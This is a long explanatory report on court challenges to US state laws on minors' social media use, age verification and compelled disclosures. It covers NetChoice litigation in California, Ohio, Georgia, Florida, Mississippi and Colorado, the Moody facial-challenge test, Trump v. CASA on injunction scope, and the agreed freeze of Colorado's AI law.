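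Nebraska also argued that *Brown* was different because LB 383 let minors open accounts with a parent's consent. Gerrard replied that California's law had a similar exception, since parents could buy the games for their children. The Supreme Court had counted that exception against the law, reasoning that one parent's approval should not be enough if the games were as dangerous as the state believed.

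The duty to show parents their children's posts and messages survived because parents decide whether to look, and the child can speak either way. The state itself restricts nothing, though a teenager might well find parental access more intrusive than asking permission once. Gerrard noted that the two sides had spent relatively little time on this duty, so his ruling on it is less thoroughly tested than the rest.

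The split was possible because LB 383 has a severability clause, in which the legislature declares that it would have passed the law even without any invalid parts. NetChoice had also challenged only some of the duties.

The remaining duties may be hard to apply, because without an age check a platform owes them only for users it knows or reasonably believes to be under 18. Gerrard allowed enforcement "to the extent possible or practicable." His order is directed only at the attorney general, but LB 383 also lets individuals harmed by a violation sue for damages.

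### The Supreme Court accepted an age check for pornography

The best precedent for the states is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which concerned a Texas law, HB 1181. The law requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2023. A trade group for the adult industry sued, and a federal judge blocked the law on August 31, the day before it was to take effect.

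The Fifth Circuit suspended that order within weeks. In March 2024 it threw out the block on the age check, holding that the requirement only had to be rational. The Supreme Court declined to halt enforcement that April but agreed in July to hear the case. On June 27, 2025, it upheld the age check by six votes to three. Texas had been able to enforce the requirement for most of the case.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny, a harder test than the Fifth Circuit had used. The majority reasoned that states' power to keep minors from material that is obscene for them includes the power to check ages by ordinary means. Adults have a right to see much of this material, but the majority considered the burden on them incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny, as the Court did in 2004 when it left the Child Online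 Protection Act blocked.

Judges who block social media laws read the decision narrowly. Gerrard took it to mean that states can require age checks to keep children from unprotected speech. LB 383 might be valid to that extent, but it also restricted speech about politics, religion and art. Giles made a similar point about SB 854, which was not limited to any category of speech that states may ban. Clay even cited the decision against Ohio, because under the decision the test that is easiest for a state to pass applies only to laws that do not touch fundamental rights.

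Other judges have been more willing to accept age checks on general platforms. In the November 2025 Florida ruling, the judges disagreed about the scope of both *Brown* and *Paxton*, AEI reported. Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote for the majority that HB 3 only kept children from creating accounts on platforms with addictive features, according to Washington County News. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, calling the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face" and warning that it would force adults to verify their ages too.

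Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, sees the Ohio decision as a sign that age checks are spreading beyond pornography. In July 2026, after that decision, the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a much broader app store law that a judge had blocked, as Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reported. App stores carry news, religious and educational apps as well as adult ones. But the justices were ruling on an emergency request, and have not decided whether the law is valid.

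### Vague wording and Section 230

Challengers often also claim that a law is too vague. A law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. In Ohio, the trial judge found two provisions too vague: a rule covering sites "reasonably anticipated to be accessed by children" and an exemption for "established" and "widely recognized" news outlets.

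Ohio replied that its list of factors for identifying such sites closely followed federal rules on children's privacy, and that companies had 90 days to correct mistakes. Clay rejected both arguments, because copying a federal list did not make the factors clearer, and the 90 days were available only to companies already in "substantial compliance," a term the law did not define.

He still rejected the vagueness claim, because NetChoice had to show that the law was vague in all its applications. Some sites might be unsure whether the law covered them, but it clearly covered several of NetChoice's members. Goodreads hosts book discussions among teenagers, and TikTok and YouTube run services for children under 13. This kind of claim is hard for large platforms to win when the law plainly covers them.

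The other common addition is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. It overrides state laws that conflict with it. NetChoice used it to challenge the part of Georgia's law that limits the personal data platforms may use to show ads to users under 16.

The Eleventh Circuit rejected that argument on October 15, 2026, in a passage that Reason quoted. The judges held that the rule governs platforms' own ad targeting and does not make them liable for other people's words. By that reasoning, Section 230 offers little protection against duties that concern only a company's own handling of data.

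## When is a duty to publish warnings, policies or risk reports unconstitutional?

The First Amendment protects silence as well as speech, and in 1988 the Supreme Court saw no difference of "constitutional significance" between compelled speech and compelled silence. A law compels disclosure when it makes a company publish a warning or report information it would otherwise withhold. Forcing someone to deliver a message changes the content of what they say, so courts start from strict scrutiny.

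Courts review requirements to disclose plain commercial facts more leniently than most other compelled speech. Without this exception, food labeling and loan disclosure laws would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge. The exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a dispute over a lawyer's advertisement.

### The exception and its limits

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. Ohio's rules also required him to disclose that they might still owe court costs, but he did not. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that requirement, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own services. A state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information of this kind if the duty is reasonably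 related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited when courts can apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five justices refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, which left room to argue about new ones.

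A judge now works through roughly these questions:

1. Does the law make the company say something? If it mainly regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally, this line of cases may not apply.
2. Is the required statement commercial speech, meaning speech that does no more than propose a transaction? In close cases judges ask whether it is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. If it is not commercial, strict scrutiny applies.
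3. If it is commercial, is it purely factual and uncontroversial? If so, the lenient *Zauderer* test applies. If not, the judge applies intermediate scrutiny.
4. Does the duty pass the test that applies?

A statement counts as uncontroversial only if nobody disputes its truth in good faith on scientific or evidentiary grounds and it is not central to an ongoing political or moral debate. Judge William Martínez (2025) took that definition from an earlier appeals ruling when he blocked Colorado's health warnings in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

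The second question often decides the case. A disclosure duty rarely survives strict scrutiny, because the state could usually publish the information itself, which is an obvious and less restrictive option.

### A price notice that survived

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers sellers that set a price using "personal data specific to such consumer," as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025). Sellers must print a sentence written by the legislature beside that price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Retail Insight Network reported that a violation can cost up to $1,000.

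Retailers sued on July 2, 2025, less than two months after the governor signed the law. In its complaint, the National Retail Federation (2025) called the notice a misleading "government-scripted opinion." It said the state had no evidence that algorithmic pricing deceives anyone, and that the state had exempted large parts of the consumer economy without explanation. Retailers also use algorithms to offer loyalty discounts, and they feared the notice would make a helpful practice look sinister.

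Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on October 8. He applied the *Zauderer* test and found that the notice helps prevent confusion about how a seller set a price. The notice is accurate for every seller that must print it, because the law covers only sellers that set prices the way the notice describes. The retailers were really objecting to what shoppers might infer from it.

A dismissal is a stronger result for a state than the denial of a preliminary injunction, because the claim fails even if the challenger's factual allegations are true. Whether the federation appealed is unconfirmed.

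### Reports on hate speech and misinformation

California's AB 587, enacted in September 2022, applies to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. It required them to tell the attorney general twice a year "whether the current version of the terms of service defines" six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment, and to supply any definitions. They also had to describe their policies on those categories and report how many posts they had flagged in each. Companies that omitted or misrepresented the required information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

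X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023. The trial judge, William Shubb, refused to block the law that December. He admitted that the reports did not fit easily into the definition of commercial speech, but he followed two other appeals courts in applying *Zauderer*. He considered the reports factual because companies only had to describe their existing policies.

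The Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge on September 4, 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but thought that a company's opinions about those terms, and its reasons for them, were not. The required reports would reveal, for example, whether a company regarded rhetoric from campus protests as hate speech or posts about election fraud as misinformation.

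California called the law a transparency measure, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that if a disclosure counted as commercial just because customers might care about it, a state could make a platform reveal its managers' political affiliations.

Smith gave a weaker answer to California's best argument, which was that companies did not have to adopt any definition, only report those they had. He called this "immaterial or at least non-dispositive" in a footnote. But a company that copies out its existing rule on harassment has not obviously expressed a new opinion. Smith was more persuasive when he pointed out that the state had chosen the categories. A company that organized its rules differently would have to describe them in the state's terms, and would attract criticism whatever it reported.

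Once Smith classified the reports as noncommercial speech, the case was effectively over, because California did not argue that the reporting requirement could pass strict scrutiny. He suggested that a company could disclose whether it moderated certain kinds of speech without having to define them, but he did not say that a law requiring only that disclosure would be valid.

X and California settled in February 2025. They agreed that the duties tied to the six categories violated the First Amendment, and California agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, Courthouse News reported. The final judgment, entered in March, permanently blocked those duties and dismissed X's other claims, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

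AB 587 still requires companies to post their terms of service and report how they enforce them. The attorney general's office said it would enforce these remaining provisions. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, law professor Eric Goldman called AB 587 "basically a smoldering wreck" and doubted that the office was eager to enforce it, because an enforcement suit would invite as-applied challenges.

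### Reports on what might harm children

Three weeks before the X decision, the same three judges ruled in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) on the risk reports required by California's Design Code. They heard both appeals on the same day, and Smith wrote both opinions.

The Design Code required a business to report, for each online product children were likely to use, any risk of "material detriment to children" arising from its data practices. The business had to address eight points, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content." It then had to write "a timed plan to mitigate or eliminate" the risks before children used the product.

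California argued that a company could assess the risk of exposure without deciding what was harmful. Smith answered with the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject. A company cannot tell whether seeing that material is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders harms children.

The duty to mitigate further weakened the state's case, because a company that had identified harmful content would have to keep children away from it. Smith concluded that the law therefore turned businesses into censors. He applied strict scrutiny and listed less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters and teaching families to use them.

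NetChoice could challenge the reporting duty on its face because every covered business had to write the same kind of report. The judges were much less willing to allow a facial challenge to the Design Code's ban on dark patterns, since nobody had established how often that ban would affect speech at all. Judge Smith in the X case and Judge Martínez in Colorado also allowed facial challenges because the duty in each case was uniform. Disclosure duties are therefore unusually easy to challenge before they take effect.

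Smith also indicated that some reporting duties would be easier to defend. He described as purely factual another California privacy rule, which requires companies that handle the data of at least ten million consumers to report how many requests they receive to delete or correct it. He wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks to the government "might not create a problem," because the flaw here was that the risk in question was exposure to disfavored speech. He left open whether a report limited to features that prolong use, or to the collection of sensitive data, would survive. These remarks could help defend the reporting duties in frontier AI laws, but they were not part of what the court had to decide.

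On appeal, the court upheld only the part of the original injunction that blocked these reports and the provisions that depended on them, as *Netchoice v. AG California* (2025) recounts.

### Health warnings in Colorado

Colorado's law requires platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to explain to minors "the impact of social media on the developing brain" and on young people's health. Peer-reviewed research or a state collection of resources must support the information. A platform can design its own method or show a pop-up once a minor has spent an hour on the service in a day or is using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up must then reappear at least every 30 minutes. Fines are up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer counts as a separate violation.

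Attorney General Philip Weiser argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, because users give their attention and data in exchange for the service. Martínez focused on the warning itself and treated it as noncommercial, because it was not an advertisement, it concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and platforms had no financial reason to give it. He therefore applied strict scrutiny in November 2025.

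Much of that reasoning would also apply to the warning on a cigarette pack, which is not an advertisement either and which manufacturers have no financial reason to print. The usual reply is that a pack warning accompanies a product at the point of sale. The Ninth Circuit treats retail product warnings as commercial speech because they convey the terms of a transaction. It is much less clear whether a teenager who opens Instagram is entering into a transaction.

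In 2024 the Fifth Circuit classified health warnings on pornography sites as commercial speech but still blocked them, finding their scientific claims too contested for the lenient test. Martínez distinguished that case because social media companies curate feeds, which the Supreme Court regards as expression. Even if Martínez had treated Colorado's warnings as commercial speech, the state could still have lost on whether their claims were too contested, which Martínez never had to decide.

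Applying strict scrutiny, Martínez found that Colorado had less restrictive options, such as informing minors itself, and the same act already set up a collection of research for schools. Weiser replied that school classes cannot replace a warning at the moment of use, which is sensible, but the state offered no evidence for it. Weiser also stressed that platforms could choose their own wording. Martínez thought this made no difference, because the constitutional problem was that the law made them speak at all.

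Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit, arguing that the warnings belong to a "longstanding tradition" of measures to keep commercial speech accurate (MediaPost, *Colorado Urges Court To Reinstate Social Media Warnings*). Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a supporting brief that called the warnings "fact-based notices about their products" (MediaPost, *Colorado 'Warning Label' Constitutional, States Argue*). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups countered in a brief that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026).

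The Tenth Circuit will not settle that argument in this case. Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026). The foundation, which had filed a brief supporting NetChoice, gave no reason for the withdrawal. The preliminary injunction remains in place.

Other courts may decide the question first. NetChoice sued in April 2026 over a Minnesota law that requires mental health warnings for all users, calling the law a "backdoor" way to regulate speech (Grande, 2026, *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate*). On November 13 it sued New York over warnings that the state would write (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

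### Facts about a product, opinions about speech

The two California laws contained several disclosure duties, and some of them survived. The table sets them beside the New York and Colorado duties.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Position |
|---|---|---|
| New York: say that an algorithm set the price using personal data | Shoppers | Upheld Oct. 2025; any appeal unconfirmed |
| AB 587: post the terms of service | The public | Enforceable; X did not pursue this point on appeal |
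| AB 587: report how the company enforces its terms, without reference to named topics | Attorney general | Enforceable; the Ninth Circuit did not rule on its validity |
| AB 587: report definitions, policies and counts for six named topics | Attorney general | Permanently blocked March 2025 |
| Design Code: give privacy information and terms in language suited to children | Users | Enforceable after the March 2026 ruling |
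| Design Code: report risks to children, including harmful content | Attorney general, on request and in confidence | Blocked since Sept. 2023 |
| Colorado: explain the effects of social media on young people's health | Users under 18 | Blocked; state dropped its appeal Dec. 2026 |

Confidentiality does not explain these results. New York's notice is shown to every affected shopper, while the Design Code's risk reports were to stay confidential even after the state received them. Smith thought confidentiality might count slightly in California's favor because it reduced the burden on companies, but it also made the reports less useful for informing the public.

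Control over the wording does not explain these outcomes either, since New York won even though it dictated every word of its notice, and Colorado lost even though it left the text to the platforms.

The subject of the disclosure matters more. A retailer can check from its own records whether the sentence New York requires is true. The blocked California duties concerned other people's speech, and a company could not comply without deciding what was hateful or harmful. The court blocked AB 587's required counts of flagged posts along with its required definitions, because companies had to sort the posts into the same contested categories before counting them.

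Colorado's law fits this explanation less well because it didn't require platforms to judge users' posts. Martínez blocked it because he saw social media's health effects as a matter of public debate rather than information about a product. Of the four rulings, this is the one another court could most easily decide differently.

The pattern also rests on very few judges. One panel decided both California appeals, and Martínez relied heavily on its opinions.

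### Is a report to the government speech at all?

California's more basic defense of the Design Code's risk reports was that they did not make companies express any message, because the reports went only to the attorney general, on request, and stayed confidential. The state described them as an incidental part of a law about data. It also said they were an incentive, because companies that completed them got 90 days to fix violations without penalty.

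This view has considerable merit. Businesses routinely file tax returns, accident records and emissions data, and few people would call that self-expression. If every such duty had to be the least restrictive way to achieve its purpose, regulators would struggle to learn about the industries they supervise.

NetChoice replied that a duty to write an analysis is a duty to speak, whoever reads the result. Smith agreed, writing that the state had cited no authority for treating confidentiality as decisive and that the First Amendment applies even to the forced disclosure of purely commercial information. He relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. But *Bonta* was decided on the right to associate privately. It shows that requiring a confidential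 filing can violate the First Amendment, but not that every required filing is compelled speech.

His answer also leaves unclear which test applies to factual reports that are not commercial speech. The lenient test covers only commercial speech, and a confidential report to a regulator does not advertise or offer anything. Applied strictly, the sequence of questions would subject even a routine factual filing to strict scrutiny. Smith evidently did not want that result, since he distinguished the figures on privacy requests, but he did not say which test would apply to them.

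Courts outside California have also applied the First Amendment to the transfer of data. In August 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled against a New York City law that would have made delivery apps such as DoorDash share customer data with restaurants, according to Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says*. The ruling makes it harder for a state to argue that handing over facts is never speech, since customer records contain no opinions about controversial subjects. It does not settle how courts should treat reports to a regulator, because the recipients were private businesses. The AI company xAI has also challenged California's law on disclosing training data as compelled speech.

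## Why do some requests to block a law fail, or succeed and then get reversed?

California's risk report requirement was easy to challenge as a whole, in what is called a facial challenge, because every covered business had to write the same kind of report. Most laws affect different businesses in different ways, and on July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court made such laws much harder to block as a whole. Appeals courts have since relied on that decision to undo injunctions in California, Georgia and Mississippi.

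Appeals courts normally defer to a trial judge's decision on an injunction, but not when the judge used the wrong legal test. They can therefore overturn an injunction if a later Supreme Court ruling shows that the judge misunderstood the test.

### What a challenger now has to prove

In 2021 Florida and Texas limited how large social media companies could filter, rank and label their users' posts. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association challenged both laws on their face. The Eleventh Circuit found that Florida's law violated the companies' free speech rights, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

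Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, objected that everyone had focused on the giant platforms' best-known services. The laws might also cover private messages, customer reviews on a shopping site or transactions on a payment app. A rule that violates the First Amendment when it governs Facebook's feed could be constitutional when it governs a payment app. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court sends major internet case back to the lower courts*, Kagan said that "no one has paid much attention to that issue."

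A judge who hears this kind of challenge must now work out the full range of activities the law regulates, and for which companies, then decide which applications of the law are unconstitutional. The challenge succeeds only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, and the challenger has to supply the evidence.

Suppose a state requires age checks on 100 online services. The numbers here are invented.

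| What the challenger shows | Likely result of a facial challenge |
|---|---|
| The law is unconstitutional for 85 services and valid for 15 | Succeeds |
| The law is unconstitutional for 30 services and valid for 70 | Fails, although the law violates the rights of 30 services |
| The law is unconstitutional for 8 large platforms, with no evidence about the other 92 | Fails, because the judge has nothing to weigh the 8 against |

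Even if a facial challenge fails, the affected services could still seek protection for themselves through as-applied claims. Counting a law's applications is harder in real cases, because one service can contain several, such as a feed, a shop and a messaging tool. The Supreme Court also didn't say what ratio of unconstitutional to constitutional applications is enough for a facial challenge to succeed.

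A broad law can therefore be harder to block than a narrow one. The more ordinary businesses a law covers, the more valid applications the challenger has to outweigh.

A demanding test makes sense because a facial ruling throws out a law's valid applications along with the invalid ones, usually before anyone has seen how the state enforces it. But the evidence is hard to assemble. The Ninth Circuit still required it in its 2025 ruling on California's SB 976, even though it admitted that it might be "unrealistic" to expect a challenger to canvass every app and service the law could reach.

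The process is also slow. After *Moody*, Florida's 2021 law went back to Judge Robert Hinkle. In June 2026, five years after he had blocked the law and with the evidence gathered, he declined to rule for either side without a trial, as Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt's *sb 7072*.

### California's Design Code, from 2022 to 2026

The Ninth Circuit has applied *Moody* to the Design Code twice. California's legislature passed the law unanimously in 2022, and NetChoice sued that December. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the entire law in September 2023, more than nine months before it was to take effect.

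The Supreme Court decided *Moody* on the day the law was due to start. In August 2024, on the state's appeal, the Ninth Circuit kept the block on the risk reports. It canceled most of the rest of the block and sent the case back to Freeman, because she had not examined the full range of the law's applications.

NetChoice then amended its complaint to attack the law's definition of the businesses it covers, which are those whose services are "likely to be accessed by children." If that definition depended on the content of a business's site, every duty in the law would be based on content, and NetChoice would not have to go through the law's applications one by one. The state agreed to pause enforcement while Freeman considered the renewed challenge. In March 2025 she accepted the argument and blocked the whole law again. As a fallback, she also blocked seven provisions individually.

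Judge Milan Smith rejected the shortcut on March 12, 2026, in an opinion for a unanimous panel. The definition lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, and any one is enough to meet it. Some, such as cartoons or celebrities who appeal to children, may require a business to look at content. Two others depend only on how many children use the service, which businesses often know from existing data.

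California had pointed out that children can use Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, and that the law would treat those companies like any other. NetChoice did not directly answer these examples. Smith conceded that few children might use such services, but NetChoice was responsible for establishing the facts, and nobody had done so.

Placing the burden on the challenger helps states a great deal, because the state can name plausible applications of the law without proving that they exist, and the challenger has to rule them out.

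NetChoice could have avoided the problem by asking for protection for a few members. Its complaint included as-applied claims, but its request for an injunction gave them only one sentence, and Freeman rejected them. Smith remarked that NetChoice had been a party to many facial challenges and presumably knew what they required. In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief in the case, called the decision the court's "third rebuke" of NetChoice's tactics.

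The duty to estimate users' ages came back into force for similar reasons. Freeman had assumed that businesses would have to collect more private information to comply. But the state had offered evidence of methods that need no extra data, and a business can skip the estimate if it gives every user the protections meant for children. Smith thought it was unclear whether the duty kept anyone from seeing content.

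The surviving part of the second injunction depends on vagueness instead. The law forbids a business from using a child's data in a way it has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Related rules allow certain uses of data if there is a compelling reason that they are in the "best interests of children." California argued that family courts apply a best-interests standard all the time. Smith answered that a family judge studies one child's circumstances, while a business would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service. The business also could not tell whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings counted as detriment.

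On the vagueness claim, Smith did not ask NetChoice to list the law's applications. Three months later, Judge Eric Clay of the Sixth Circuit required NetChoice to show that Ohio's law was vague in every application. Laws are therefore much easier to challenge for vagueness in some regions than in others.

Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* separates the provisions that businesses now have to follow from those still on hold. The count in the table starts on July 1, 2024, when the law was due to take effect, and includes the pause the state agreed to between the two injunctions.

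| Provision | Position after March 12, 2026 | How long frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate users' ages, or protect all users as children | Enforceable | More than 20 months |
| Set high privacy by default; write notices children can understand | Enforceable | More than 20 months |
| Limits on profiling children and on collecting, reusing or misusing their data | Blocked as vague | More than 20 months by then, and continuing |
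| Ban on dark patterns | Blocked as vague | More than 20 months by then, and continuing |
| Risk reports and plans to reduce the risks | Blocked on free speech grounds | More than 20 months by then, and continuing |
| 90-day period to fix violations | Blocked along with the risk reports | More than 20 months by then, and continuing |
| Duty to enforce the company's own published policies | Unclear | At least 20 months |

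The opinion's wording leaves the last entry unclear. Freeman had blocked that duty, and Smith wrote that it was not at issue in the appeal. But his closing order canceled everything in her injunction except the blocks on the data rules and dark patterns.

The 90-day grace period was tied to the risk reports, so it was blocked along with them. This hurts the businesses that NetChoice represents, because a business that breaks one of the surviving rules now faces penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, with no right to correct the mistake first. NetChoice argued that the legislature would not have passed the law without the grace period, so the remaining provisions should be blocked too. Freeman had agreed, noting that the bill passed only after lawmakers added the grace period. Smith found this inconclusive because the same amendments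 changed other parts of the bill, and he sent the question back to her.

### Two defeats in two days

The Eleventh Circuit ruled against NetChoice twice, on October 14 and 15, 2026, for different reasons. The second ruling, on Georgia's parental-consent law, was based on a lack of proof. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that NetChoice had not provided even a full list of its members that the law covered. It gave examples, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and said the law covered other sites too, but named none that hosted unprotected speech.

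Newsom's court had made the same mistake in *Moody*. The Supreme Court largely agreed with its view of the First Amendment but vacated its ruling because the lower court had considered only the law's most obvious applications. Newsom wrote, in a passage that Reason quoted, that the judges had learned that lesson "the hard way."

The trial judge in Georgia, Amy Totenberg, had also found the law's "commercially reasonable" age verification standard too vague. NetChoice acknowledged on appeal that she had raised this point herself. The Eleventh Circuit held that a judge can't block a law on a theory the challenger never pleaded, because the state has had no chance to answer it. An unpleaded argument can therefore help a challenger in the trial court and then become a reason for reversal.

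The Florida ruling was the more serious loss for NetChoice because the judges thought the law was probably valid. A challenger who loses for lack of evidence can gather more and try again, but more evidence may not change that view.

Courts had already ruled both for and against the trade groups challenging HB 3, which bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms. The trial judge dismissed their first complaint in March 2025 because they had not established standing, according to NetChoice. They won an injunction with a second complaint, but the Eleventh Circuit suspended the injunction less than six months later.

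The three judges who decided the full appeal in October 2026 accepted that HB 3 affects speech, but found that it "likely does so in a content-neutral manner" (Ed White, Associated Press, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*, 2026). They concluded that the law was likely constitutional and threw out the injunction (Rohrer, *Federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law*, 2026). Like the injunction, their decision is a prediction about whether HB 3 is valid, not a final ruling.

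### Mississippi: probably unconstitutional, but in force

Mississippi passed HB 1126 in 2024, after a teenager who had been sexually blackmailed on Instagram died by suicide (SCOTUSblog). A federal judge blocked the law on July 1, 2024, the day it was to take effect. The Supreme Court decided *Moody* the same day, so the parties had argued the case under the earlier approach. The Fifth Circuit (2025) canceled the injunction that April, holding that the trial judge had to analyze the facts in more detail.

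NetChoice changed its approach and filed a new complaint in May. On June 18, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi blocked the law again. This time the judge found it unconstitutional as applied to certain NetChoice members, so the court did not have to examine every way the law could apply.

Despite the narrower claim, the Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction on July 17 in a one-line order that gave no reasons, according to NetChoice. Four days later, NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction, and the justices refused on August 14.

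Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted to leave the law in force although he thought it was likely unconstitutional, and he listed seven other federal trial courts that had blocked similar state laws.

Appeals courts have since overturned or narrowed the blocks in four of the seven cases on that list, those from California, Florida, Georgia and Ohio. Kavanaugh also relied on the Supreme Court's own precedents, which still stand, but judges now disagree more openly about how they apply to social media accounts.

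After the Supreme Court's order, the case continued in the Fifth Circuit, which heard Mississippi's appeal on February 3, 2026, and had not ruled by late July. By then the state had been free to enforce the law against NetChoice's members for just over a year.

That July the same court gave NetChoice a new argument. It upheld a trade group's injunction against part of Texas's HB 18 because Section 230 overrides the law's requirement to monitor and filter content, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026). In the same decision, it canceled a student group's separate injunction because the group lacked standing.

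NetChoice told the judges that the Texas ruling also supports blocking Mississippi's law, which has its own monitoring and filtering duty, according to MLex's *NetChoice says win against Texas law supports stay of Mississippi child-safety law* (2026). If the judges agree, their ruling would rest on a conflict with federal law. They could then avoid much of the free speech dispute and might leave the law's other duties in place.

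### Who an injunction protects

The second Mississippi order protected only some of NetChoice's members. According to The Washington Times (2025), NetChoice said the law affected nine of their services: Facebook, Instagram, Dreamwidth, Pinterest, Nextdoor, Snapchat, YouTube, Reddit and X. These belong to eight companies, because Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram. The order did not stop the attorney general from enforcing the law against anyone else.

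Nine days after that order, the Supreme Court limited how broadly federal judges can block a law or policy. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) concerned President Donald Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, which several judges had blocked nationwide. The justices held, six to three, that federal courts probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but should not extend an order further just to protect other people.

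The case involved a federal policy, but its reasoning concerns the powers of federal courts, so it also matters in suits against state officials. Complete relief for a plaintiff can still help people who didn't sue. If a court orders a noisy neighbor to turn down the music because one resident sued, the whole street benefits. A block on enforcing an age-check law, however, can protect only the company that sued, because an attorney general can easily leave that company alone and pursue another. The decision also left room for class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent a larger group.

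A trade association could win a facial challenge by showing that a law is invalid in nearly all its applications and still get protection only for its members. Whether a challenge is facial or as-applied determines what the challenger has to prove, but the scope of the court's order determines who benefits.

Other companies then have to join the association, bring their own suits, or hope the state doesn't enforce the law against them. A small company may not be able to afford its own suit. A preliminary order from one trial judge doesn't bind other courts, but a published appeals ruling would help these companies because trial judges in that region have to follow it.

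An injunction that covers only some sites can also weaken the challenger's position. Mississippi could cite the lack of complaints about access to other sites only because the first injunction did not cover those sites. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the law was harmless, because small sites may have ignored it or not known about it, but NetChoice had the burden of showing harm.

### A dispute about the starting date

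A court can delay rules without finding any part of them unlawful. In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. The measure required the agency to adopt new regulations by July 1, 2022, and allowed enforcement to begin on July 1, 2023. The agency completed the first set of regulations on March 29, 2023, almost nine months late.

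The California Chamber of Commerce sued in state court, arguing that the two dates showed voters meant to give businesses a year to prepare, and that businesses should not lose that year because the agency was late. On June 30, 2023, the day before enforcement could begin, a Sacramento judge agreed and barred the agency from enforcing the new regulations until March 29, 2024. Because the order stopped the agency itself, it benefited every business the regulations covered, including those that had never gone to court. The privacy statute and the older regulations remained enforceable.

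A state appeals court reversed that decision on February 9, 2024, in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court*. The judges found nothing in the measure that required a one-year gap between a regulation and its enforcement. The chamber lost, but its members had already gained more than seven months of delay, and the reversal brought enforcement forward by only seven weeks.

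## What is an agreed freeze, and what did one do to Colorado's AI law?

On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, from enforcing the state's AI law, which was due to take effect nine weeks later. Weiser and Elon Musk's xAI, which was suing him, had jointly asked for the order. The judge did not decide whether the law was valid.

In an agreed freeze, a state promises not to enforce a law for a time. The agreement becomes a stipulated stay of enforcement when the two sides file it with a court. Colorado's law never came into force. The governor signed a narrower replacement 17 days after the order, and the freeze carried over to the new law.

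### Why each side signs

A freeze spares both sides a rushed hearing on a preliminary injunction. The state also avoids a written opinion against its law that challengers elsewhere could cite.

A challenger that agrees to a freeze avoids the risk of losing, but gives up the chance of a ruling it could use in other states. That loss probably matters more to a trade association like NetChoice than to a single company. xAI also had a recent defeat to consider. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge had refused to block a California law on AI training data, which xAI challenged in December 2025.

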